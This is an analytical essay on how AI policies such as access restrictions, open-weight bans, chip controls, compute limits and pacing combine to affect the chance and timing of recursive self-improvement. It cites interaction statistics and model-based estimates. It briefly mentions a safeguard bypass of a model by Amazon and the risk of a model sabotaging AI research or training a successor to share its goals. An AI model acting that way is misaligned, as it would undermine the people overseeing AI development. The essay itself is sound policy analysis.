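People choosing between policies usually want effects in percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, but the risk ratio is 2.5 in both, which suggests that it doesn't matter who gets the drug. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the STROBE statement, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for epidemiology, which describes a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for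 public health and clinical decisions.

The same argument applies to AI policy. If RSI would do the same harm whenever it happened, preventing it in 10 futures out of 100 is worth twice as much as preventing it in 5, whatever the starting probability. A government can also use the additive scale to judge whether it matters that policies are adopted together. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* explains that two risk factors are independent on this scale when the number of cases doesn't depend on how often they act together. If two policies are independent in this sense, a government that adopts each of them half the time will see RSI equally often whether it adopts them together or separately.

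A relative figure can make the same forecast sound quite different. With both policies in force, the workshop's probability of RSI falls by 30 points, or by a third. Equivalently, the chance of avoiding RSI quadruples, and the odds of RSI fall to a sixth of what they were. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies in which the scale used to report a benefit affected how likely physicians were to treat a patient. The choice of scale probably influences legislators at least as much.

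None of this makes the additive rule a good way to predict a missing cell, because a forecaster needs an effect that stays the same when the other policy comes into force, and effects measured in percentage points often don't. Engels and colleagues, whose work VanderWeele and Knol describe, compared 125 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of several trials). The effect varied detectably between trials in 47% of them when measured as a risk difference, and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio. VanderWeele and Knol caution that variation may just be easier to detect with the risk difference. The evidence is also about drugs in different groups of patients, so it may not apply to laws about AI.

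Huitfeldt and colleagues offer a better guide because they choose the scale based on how the treatment works. Following Sheps, they prefer the risk ratio for treatments that lower risk and the ratio of survival chances for treatments that raise it. Penicillin, for example, prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain. If such strains are equally common in two groups, penicillin prevents the same share of cases in each, so the risk ratio is the same even if one group has far more cases. The survival ratio would stay constant only if going without penicillin were enough to cause the fever by itself, which is absurd.

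Like penicillin, a limit on computing power might stop a fixed share of attempts at RSI, however they began. Its risk ratio would then be the natural thing to carry over. But unrestricted access to hosted models could itself be enough for RSI, so restricting access is more like removing asbestos from a building, which takes away one cause and leaves the others. The noisy-OR rule fits that better, so the last row of the table is probably the best starting point for the workshop's two policies.

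Pharmacologists can test any such rule with a "sham experiment", in which a researcher unknowingly combines a drug with itself. A drug can't interact with itself, so a good rule should find neither synergy nor redundancy. Bliss independence fails this test, but the main alternative, Loewe additivity, passes because it treats two drugs as independent when a portion of one can replace a portion of the other without changing the effect. In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) found from the original papers that Bliss had in mind drugs with different targets, while Loewe had in mind drugs with the same target. They conclude that the two models complement each other.

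*Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* defends Bliss by arguing that in practice nobody splits one drug into two doses and calls it a combination. Governments, however, do sometimes duplicate policies. Suppose a legislature passes the workshop's API restriction and a regulator then issues the same restriction again. If the first restriction lowers the probability of RSI from 90% to 67%, the probability stays at 67% after the second. The additive rule predicts 44%, risk ratios predict 50%, odds ratios predict 31%, and noisy-OR predicts −9%. Two laws that overlap heavily will cause a smaller error of the same kind, so forecasters should check that policies have different targets before applying any of the four rules.

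### More than two policies

Each new policy doubles the number of cells, because every existing combination can occur with or without it, so n policies require 2ⁿ cells. A forecaster covering access restrictions, model export controls, chip export controls and compute limits needs 16 probabilities.

If the policies don't interact, a forecaster needs only one forecast for the baseline and one for each policy alone. As a compromise, she can also forecast every pair and calculate the larger combinations.

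| Policies | Cells in the full table | Forecasts needed if nothing interacts | Forecasts needed if only pairs interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 |

The reduction in the number of values to assess can be even greater when causes have more than two levels. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* describes a case in which an extended noisy-OR model reduced that number from 54 to 10.

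The pairwise method assumes that the interaction between any two policies is the same whether or not a third is in force. On the additive scale, it predicts the probability under three policies by adding the three probabilities for pairs, subtracting the three for single policies, and adding back the baseline. If the baseline is 90%, each policy alone gives 85% and each pair gives 50%, the prediction is 150 − 255 + 90, or −15%. A probability can't be negative, so the interactions can't all stay the same here.

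A poor choice of scale can create interactions that the pairwise method misses. Suppose RSI has three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, and each policy completely closes a different one. The probability of RSI is 87.5% with no policies, 75% with one, 50% with two and zero with all three. The pairwise method, applied in percentage points, predicts 12.5% with all three. If the forecaster multiplies the chances of avoiding RSI instead, she gets the correct answer using only the baseline and the single-policy results.

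No scale gives the right prediction if the policies have an effect only when all of them are in place. Suppose developers can switch freely among three routes to RSI, and each of three policies closes one route. The probability of RSI stays at 90% under any one or two policies and falls to 20% under all three. Because no single policy or pair has any effect, all four rules, with or without pairwise interactions, predict 90% for the three policies together.

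## Alternative routes: hosted models, open models and foreign developers

Developers who lose one route to RSI usually move their money and skills to another. This substitution is the main reason to expect synergy between AI policies, because a second policy can block the route that more developers take as a result of the first.

The noisy-OR rule allows for several routes but assumes that blocking one leaves the others' chances unchanged. Suppose hosted models have a 40% chance of producing RSI and open models, independently, have a 20% chance, so the overall probability is 52%. If a government closes the hosted route and no developers switch to open models, a 20% chance remains. If the displaced developers do switch, they might raise the open route's chance to 35%. Closing only the open route might likewise raise the hosted route's chance to 50%. The noisy-OR rule combines these two single-policy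 figures with the 52% baseline to predict a 32% chance of RSI under both policies. But the true chance is zero, because both routes are closed. Substitution can therefore produce synergy even on the scale that suits independent routes.

How much activity moves depends on how good the alternative is and whether the policies reach it.

### Access restrictions and open models

A rule on hosted models achieves little if developers can download something comparable. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model passed if it scored higher than the older leader in just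 5% of resampled versions of the scores. When the open model's central estimate also had to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag is probably longer. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture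 assembly. For research work, six to eight months is probably a better guess than four.

Even eight months is a short delay if the forecast runs for several years. If everyone who lost access under a restriction moved to open models, and those models stayed eight months behind the restricted ones, the restriction would delay RSI past the forecast's deadline only if RSI would otherwise have arrived in the final eight months.

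Some evidence suggests that users do switch. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls such figures somewhat misleading, because most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. The businesses Axios describes were also looking for cheaper models for routine work, whereas a developer attempting RSI may need the best model available. Still, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A self-improving scaffold depends on the same coding and agentic skills.

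Developers can also improve a weaker model's performance without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and include among them better scaffolds, extra computation while the model works, and access to special data or equipment. With one technique for using extra computation, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

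These gains weaken both of the workshop's policies. A developer who loses access to a hosted model can compensate by building a better scaffold around an open one. Under the workshop's ban on open release, a company could legally publish a model just below the capability limit, and users could then push it past the limit with a better scaffold. If this happened often, the joint probability of RSI would fall less than the simple substitution argument implies. However, Goemans and colleagues point out that complex scaffolds may benefit strong models more than weak ones. In that case, better scaffolds would widen the gap between hosted and open models, and an access restriction would hinder developers more.

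A larger problem for this pair of policies is that the workshop's ban would bind only people in the United States. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with about 141 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025. An American ban would leave Kimi available to everyone, including Americans, so developers could still use it after the two policies closed the other two routes.

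China's government seems unlikely to stop developers from releasing open models soon. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, commentators read a speech by Xi Jinping as a strident defence of keeping models open. The US government might try to restrict Chinese models itself. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that American policymakers have discussed this and that Chinese developers are worried. A US law could stop many American companies from using the models, but it wouldn't remove them from computers abroad.

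Developers could also release fewer open models for commercial reasons. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, and Meta has wavered after publicly championing open ones. If the leading developers all stopped publishing weights, open models would undermine an access restriction less, and a ban on open release would add little. A forecaster should therefore expect strong synergy between the two measures only if good open models keep appearing and the ban covers most of them, which an American ban currently would not.

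### Chip controls and a slower American frontier

Foreign developers become the alternative route when a government slows down its own companies. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". That August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which defines pacing as moderating when developers reach a specified level of capability. One of its proposals would require companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers. The group would prefer an international agreement but thinks the United States could usefully start alone.

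Chip export controls could make such a policy more effective. For example, suppose an American company would reach the RSI threshold in 24 months and a Chinese company would reach it seven months later. If pacing delays the American company by 12 months and chip controls delay the Chinese company by 12, the threshold is first reached 12 months later than it would have been, compared with seven months later under pacing alone.

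| Policies in force | American company reaches threshold | Chinese company reaches threshold | RSI first arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | month 24 | month 31 | month 24 |
| Chip controls | month 24 | month 43 | month 24 |
| Pacing | month 36 | month 31 | month 31 |
| Both | month 36 | month 43 | month 36 |

Chip controls alone don't delay RSI, because the American company reaches it first anyway. Pacing alone delays it by seven months, and the two policies together delay it by twelve, so chip controls add five months when pacing is also in force.

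The seven-month lag is realistic. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. AI Futures Project estimates the raw lead at about 4 to 8 months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies currently learn so much from them. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they distil American models by training their own models on the outputs. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal.

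The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. The estimate of four to eight months is the backward-looking gap, or how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones, while the year is how long China would take to match today's American models. Taking a year to cover four to eight months of progress would mean moving at between a third and two-thirds of the usual speed. scaling01 also thinks that Kimi K3's scores have made the American lead less clear than it used to be.

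China's dependence on American models changes the result in the table. If the Chinese company needs 12 months instead of seven to make up its lag during an American pause, it reaches the threshold five months later, in month 36. Pacing then delays RSI by the full 12 months without any chip controls. A forecaster who believes China learns mostly from American models has more reason to favour pacing, but less reason to expect synergy with chip controls during the first year. Chip controls would matter again if the pause lasted longer.

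The evidence on distillation is patchy. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortfall in computing power, but not the full tenfold gap. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

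Copying ideas helps too, but more slowly. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Larger companies can also copy smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. All of this makes a slowdown in China plausible, but AI Futures Project's figure of a year is only an estimate. A forecaster could reasonably use anything from six months to well over a year.

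Distillation also links chip controls to access restrictions. A company must be able to query a model to distil it, so access restrictions that prevent large-scale querying could slow foreign and open developers, even though their main target might be domestic users. This would partly offset the shift to open models.

### What the chip controls now cover

A forecast that assumes "chip export controls" has to specify which ones, because the American rules have changed repeatedly. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026 it made Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips eligible for case-by-case review, replacing a presumption of denial. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that, by 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 such chips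 to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. But approvals don't necessarily lead to sales, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Its newer Blackwell chips are still barred from sale there.

Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, which is probably the clearest case of substitution in AI policy so far. Singh reports that data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly served Chinese customers since the 2022 controls. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Some of the growth in renting would have happened without the controls, since demand for computing power was rising everywhere.

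In November 2026 the US government tried to close this route with an interim final rule, described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Exporters need a licence to sell AI chips to a third-party data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China, or in any of about twenty other places, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

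By May, the Commerce Department had approved direct sales of chips amounting to more than a thousand times this limit. A forecaster who assumed the May policy would therefore expect a much smaller delay in China than one who assumed a complete ban on sales and rentals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions, so the rules may stay roughly as they are for now.

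The controls could be enforced less strictly than they are written. Singh describes a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models with Blackwell chips. If he is right, the controls did not keep the best hardware from the companies it was most important to slow.

### Does pacing give away the lead?

The usual objection to pacing is that Chinese companies would keep going and take the lead. If they reached RSI first, pacing would have changed who developed it without preventing it. AI Futures Project replies that the United States could monitor the gap and speed up again before losing its lead. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state, so racing ahead might give China more capable models. Slowing down while improving security could even leave American companies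 with a larger lead later, but that depends on their using the time well. The group concedes that pacing aggressively too early would naively be expected to shrink the lead.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, and they want any policy to avoid disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories and countries. They want to extend the American lead over China because it would give more time to manage risks and strengthen the American position in negotiations, whether or not the government ever uses the lead for pacing. This is compatible with synergy between the two, since a government with a longer lead can pause for longer.

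Critics of chip controls argue that Chinese companies will buy domestic chips if they can't buy American ones, and that the extra revenue will help China's manufacturers catch up. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an obvious commercial interest, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, partly because China will struggle to expand its chip production quickly. It considers the outcome much more uncertain over longer periods. Chip controls may therefore make pacing more effective in a forecast for 2028 but do little, or even backfire, in one for 2036.

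### Which policy comes first

A four-cell table has a single cell for both policies, whichever the government adopts first. But the order matters when the government can't undo what happened before the second policy took effect, which is often the case. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms. It rates another six as difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing AI chips.

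A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a government can't recover them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Even an unreleased model is hard to eliminate, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody has yet found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

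Hardware spreads more slowly than weights, and most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips from the factory much more easily than they could find chips already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no records. He also describes how, if governments lose track of chips, someone could use them to train a dangerous model outside any monitored data centre. Better methods for training across scattered machines would make this easier. A government that neglects chip controls now may therefore be unable to enforce a compute limit later.

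The order in which two policies take effect can change the probability in their joint cell. Suppose an access restriction and a ban on open release will both be in force by 2028, and a company will openly release a model capable of running a self-improving scaffold in 2027 unless the ban stops it. If the ban takes effect in 2026, the probability of RSI is 20%. If it takes effect in 2028, people will already have the weights, and the probability is 45%. A forecaster who considers the two dates equally likely will enter 32.5% in the joint cell, which is wrong for either date.

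A late ban on open release would still block newer releases, but users could keep improving scaffolds for the models they already had. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. If that remains true, a ban would have to come within about a year of the first hosted model capable of RSI to keep equivalent models off home computers.

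Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. His argument is persuasive for policies on weights and chips, where mistakes are hard to undo, but starting early has drawbacks for other policies. Members of AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be clearly good today or roughly neutral. Early pacing would mostly delay fully automated coding and do less to lengthen the period after it, when a slower pace may matter more. But waiting to start pacing can weaken chip controls, because it gives China longer to build its own chip industry. Access restrictions are the easiest to postpone, since a government can impose or lift them within days.

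### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could restrict access to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an export control directive covering its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

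CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government acted after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. In late June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected organisations, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

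The order was legally an export control, but in practice it worked as an access restriction and didn't limit the open release of any model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to leading models. A forecaster who recorded the order as two policies, an export control and an access restriction, would count its effect twice. A public question on whether the United States would adopt "export controls on AI models" might have resolved as "Yes" in June, even though the government had not banned open release.

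The order affected different people from the workshop's API restrictions. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to its two best models, while hobbyists could still download Kimi K2.6. If the order had become permanent, it might have slowed research inside the company more than self-improving scaffolds outside it. But it lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so it provides little evidence of how many users would switch to open models under a lasting rule.

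Gold reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. A forecaster who counts only formal orders and laws would record no access restriction on OpenAI for that period, although the request could have had much the same effect as a formal restriction.

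## Research inputs: limits on compute and on AI labour

A compute limit deprives AI researchers of processors, and an access restriction like the June order can deprive them of AI models. Because research uses both inputs, a forecaster can estimate the policies' joint effect by writing an equation for how research output depends on each input. The equation determines how the effects combine, so she doesn't have to choose a separate combination rule. She must still convert the resulting change in research speed into a probability of RSI.

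### Two inputs and one equation

Economists call such an equation a production function. Suppose AI research has two inputs. One is compute, here the processing power that researchers use for experiments, and the other is AI labour, the research work that copies of AI models do. A common choice is a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights, it is

output = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p).

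The exponent p determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures this as the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would raise its ratio of compute to labour if labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. The table shows what remains after a policy halves AI labour, compute or both.

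| How the inputs combine | Half the AI labour | Half the compute | Half of both | Product of the separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (p = −1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Unit elasticity (p close to 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Substitutes (p = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

If labour and compute are strong complements, halving either one reduces output from 1 to 1/(½ + 1), or 0.67. Halving both reduces it to 0.50, compared with 0.44 if the effects multiplied. The two policies are partly redundant because a company that has lost half its processors has less for its AI researchers to do, so losing half of those researchers as well reduces its output by less than it otherwise would.

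The opposite holds when compute and AI labour are substitutes. A company short of processors can have its AI researchers design fewer, better experiments, and a company short of AI researchers can run more experiments and think less about each. When both inputs are scarce, neither adjustment works as well, so the joint effect of the two limits is larger than the product of their separate effects. Restrictions therefore reinforce each other when the inputs are substitutes, as they did with hosted and open models, and overlap when the inputs are complements.

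In the extreme case of perfect complements, either policy halves output by itself, and the other then adds nothing.

These comparisons multiply the policies' effects because output is a speed. If one policy halves a team's speed and another halves it again, the work takes four times as long. Adding the effects instead leads to a different conclusion. When the inputs are substitutes, each policy alone removes 27% of output, which adds up to 54%, but the two together remove only 50%. Even with perfect substitutes, where each policy alone removes 25%, the combined loss only just reaches the additive prediction.

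Halving both inputs halves output in every row, whatever the elasticity, because the function has constant returns to scale, meaning that cutting every input by the same proportion cuts output by that proportion. The joint effect can therefore be easier to forecast than either separate effect, and the more evenly a policy reduces the two inputs, the less its effect depends on the elasticity. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed a version of pacing that would come close to an equal cut. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, incentives would move both compute and talent out of the dangerous work and into uses such as serving customers and building applications.

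### Estimates of the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is very uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, the inputs were substitutes. The baseline analysis, with only 27 observations, gives an elasticity of 2.58.

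But leading models also grew during those years, so testing an idea at close to the leading scale took more compute each year. A company could therefore own far more processors without being able to run more such tests. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

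In the equal-weights example, if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, halving either input leaves 73% of output, and the two policies are mildly synergistic. If the elasticity is zero, halving the second input as well doesn't reduce output any further. Data from the same companies can support either forecast, depending on how a researcher measures an experiment.

The data are also weak. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This practically fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the lower estimate in particular could be badly wrong. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025. Their elasticity therefore describes human researchers, and AI researchers may be better or worse at making progress with fewer experiments.

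The elasticity affects RSI itself as well as the policies. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute is fixed and the inputs are complements, research effort is limited however much AI labour there is. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, self-sustaining acceleration is possible. A limit on AI labour would therefore add most to a compute limit in the futures where AI labour is most likely to produce RSI. A forecaster who is unsure of the elasticity should work out the joint effect for each possible value and average the results, because using a single middling value would hide this pattern.

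*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This elasticity describes different inputs from the other published estimates, so it isn't a compromise between them. Compute in this model is only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and humans do the tasks that AI can't. The model excludes training and experiments. The figure therefore suggests that a limit on AI labour would overlap with a shortage of human researchers, but it can't show whether AI labour and experiments are complements.

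Tadepalli's model also separates slowing progress from stopping its acceleration. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks fast enough and also gets more research out of each unit of compute fast enough. These conditions don't include the amount of compute, so a government that permanently halved the chips available to AI researchers would delay progress but wouldn't change whether it eventually accelerated by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly calculates that the feedback is not yet strong enough for this, though it seems to be getting stronger.

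### A tenfold cut in compute

Governments could cut compute by much more than half. According to a 2026 estimate based on a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in research compute would cause about a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder (the full automation of coding) and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks).

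The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and the training of leading models. In the comparison, one company's inputs stay at their full level from the moment of the cut, and the other's stay at a tenth of that level. The slowdown factor of six therefore excludes the further delay from preventing companies from buying more chips.

The estimate depends on a distinction between stocks and flows. A stock is an accumulated amount, like the water in a reservoir, and a flow is the rate at which more comes in. The model represents capability by a stock of effective compute, E. Training adds to the stock each year by an amount equal to the operations performed that year, T, times the efficiency of the current software, S:

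yearly addition to E = T × S.

A tenfold cut reduces T immediately, but the company keeps its existing models, so E doesn't fall.

Other models multiply all the compute that a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of today's software, which makes a sudden cut in compute difficult to represent. Dividing the past total by ten overstates the slowdown, because capability drops overnight, as if the company had deleted its best AI system. If the modeller leaves the total unchanged, the model applies each new algorithm's efficiency gains to training runs that finished years ago, and so understates the slowdown.

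In the stock-and-flow version, the rate of progress is the proportional growth rate of E, which is T × S/E. This rate falls tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because improving software makes each training operation add more to E, until E and S grow at the same rate. After that, the rate of progress equals the rate of software improvement, which is research effort divided by S^β. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

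The cut slows software in two ways. It divides research effort by some factor r, because there are fewer experiments and AI researchers. It also means that, by the time the company reaches any given capability, it has had to develop better software to make up for the missing compute, so its next improvement is harder to find. Solving the equations gives

slowdown = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

For example, if a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by four and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. It would be 4 if ideas never became harder to find, and would approach 10 if they became harder to find extremely quickly, because the company could then do almost nothing to replace the missing compute. The slowdown stays below 10 because the cut reduces research effort by less than a factor of ten and the company can partly replace compute with better software.

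In simulations with the median settings, the slowdown ranged only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the level of capability at which compute was cut. A cut two years before Automated Coder gave a slowdown of about 5. The wide interval comes mainly from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The next most important input is how much software progress depends on experiments, which was estimated from a poll of AI researchers. The model also treats all training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown may be somewhat larger.

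AI labour matters little to the result because research effort during this period depends almost entirely on experiment compute. In the AI Futures Model, ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. A hundred times as much coding labour only doubles it, and no amount can raise it more than fifteenfold.

The CES function shows how this happens. Suppose the inputs are strong complements, as in the first row of the table, but the company has 100 units of AI labour and one of compute. Halving the labour now leaves 99% of output, halving the compute leaves 50%, and halving both also leaves 50%. A law that halves AI labour therefore barely reduces output, with or without a compute limit. But a near-total ban could still matter, because cutting labour from 100 units to one would halve output.

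Two successive cuts in compute are simpler to combine. If the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is constant, the slowdown is a fixed power of the cut, so the slowdowns from successive cuts multiply. For example, if a tenfold cut makes progress six times slower, the exponent is 0.78, which means a fivefold cut makes progress about 3.5 times slower and a twofold cut about 1.7 times slower. If one law cuts compute fivefold and another halves what remains, the combined slowdown is 3.5 × 1.7, or about 6.

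They do seem to interact when the forecaster measures the delay in months. If the stretch of progress would otherwise have taken a year, the fivefold cut alone adds 30 months and the twofold cut alone adds about 9, but together they add 60. The extra 21 months come from applying one slowdown to a period that the other has already lengthened.

Multiplying the two laws' effects is also correct only if the second law halves the compute that remains after the first. If one law caps each company at 20% of its current compute and another caps it at 50%, the second has no additional effect. Real compute limits are often absolute ceilings like these.

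Stopping growth in compute is a milder policy than cutting the existing supply, and its effect depends heavily on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Model, stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder milestone from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed the milestone by only about a year, because companies had already acquired most of the compute they needed by then.

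### The AI Futures Project's policy runs

In its pacing proposals, AI Futures Project used its model to compare two policies. One requires companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making their models more capable. Transparency means publishing the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would therefore pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

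The group assumes that the safety research still advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is 10%. It starts the policy when companies reach Automated Coder. The size of the cut depends on what share of their compute companies would otherwise have spent on capabilities. If they would have spent half, the policy is equivalent to a fivefold cut, and the exponent of 0.78 gives a slowdown of about 3.5 times. If they would have spent 80%, the cut is eightfold and the slowdown is about five times. These conversions are rough because the exponent comes from a slightly different version of the model.

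The other policy restricts AI labour. Companies keep all their compute, but they may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

In the runs, the nine-month lag allows faster progress than the compute requirements do at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels. When models improve gradually, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one. But in one of the group's examples, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 18 months, so the permitted model would be half that period behind the newest one. The lag therefore has its largest effect if takeoff is fast, and people who doubt that RSI will be rapid give up little by accepting the lag.

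The group sees other benefits in the lag. It postpones the moment when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. It would also probably let the public use a model before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

AI Futures Project recommends adopting only one of the two policies but gives no explicit reason. One plausible reason is that the policies overlap. With a tenth of its compute, a company can run so few experiments that better AI researchers would help it less, so preventing it from using them would add less delay. Enforcing both policies would also take more work, because auditors would have to check how companies use their compute and decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group does allow a safety requirement alongside the lag, so it isn't against every combination.

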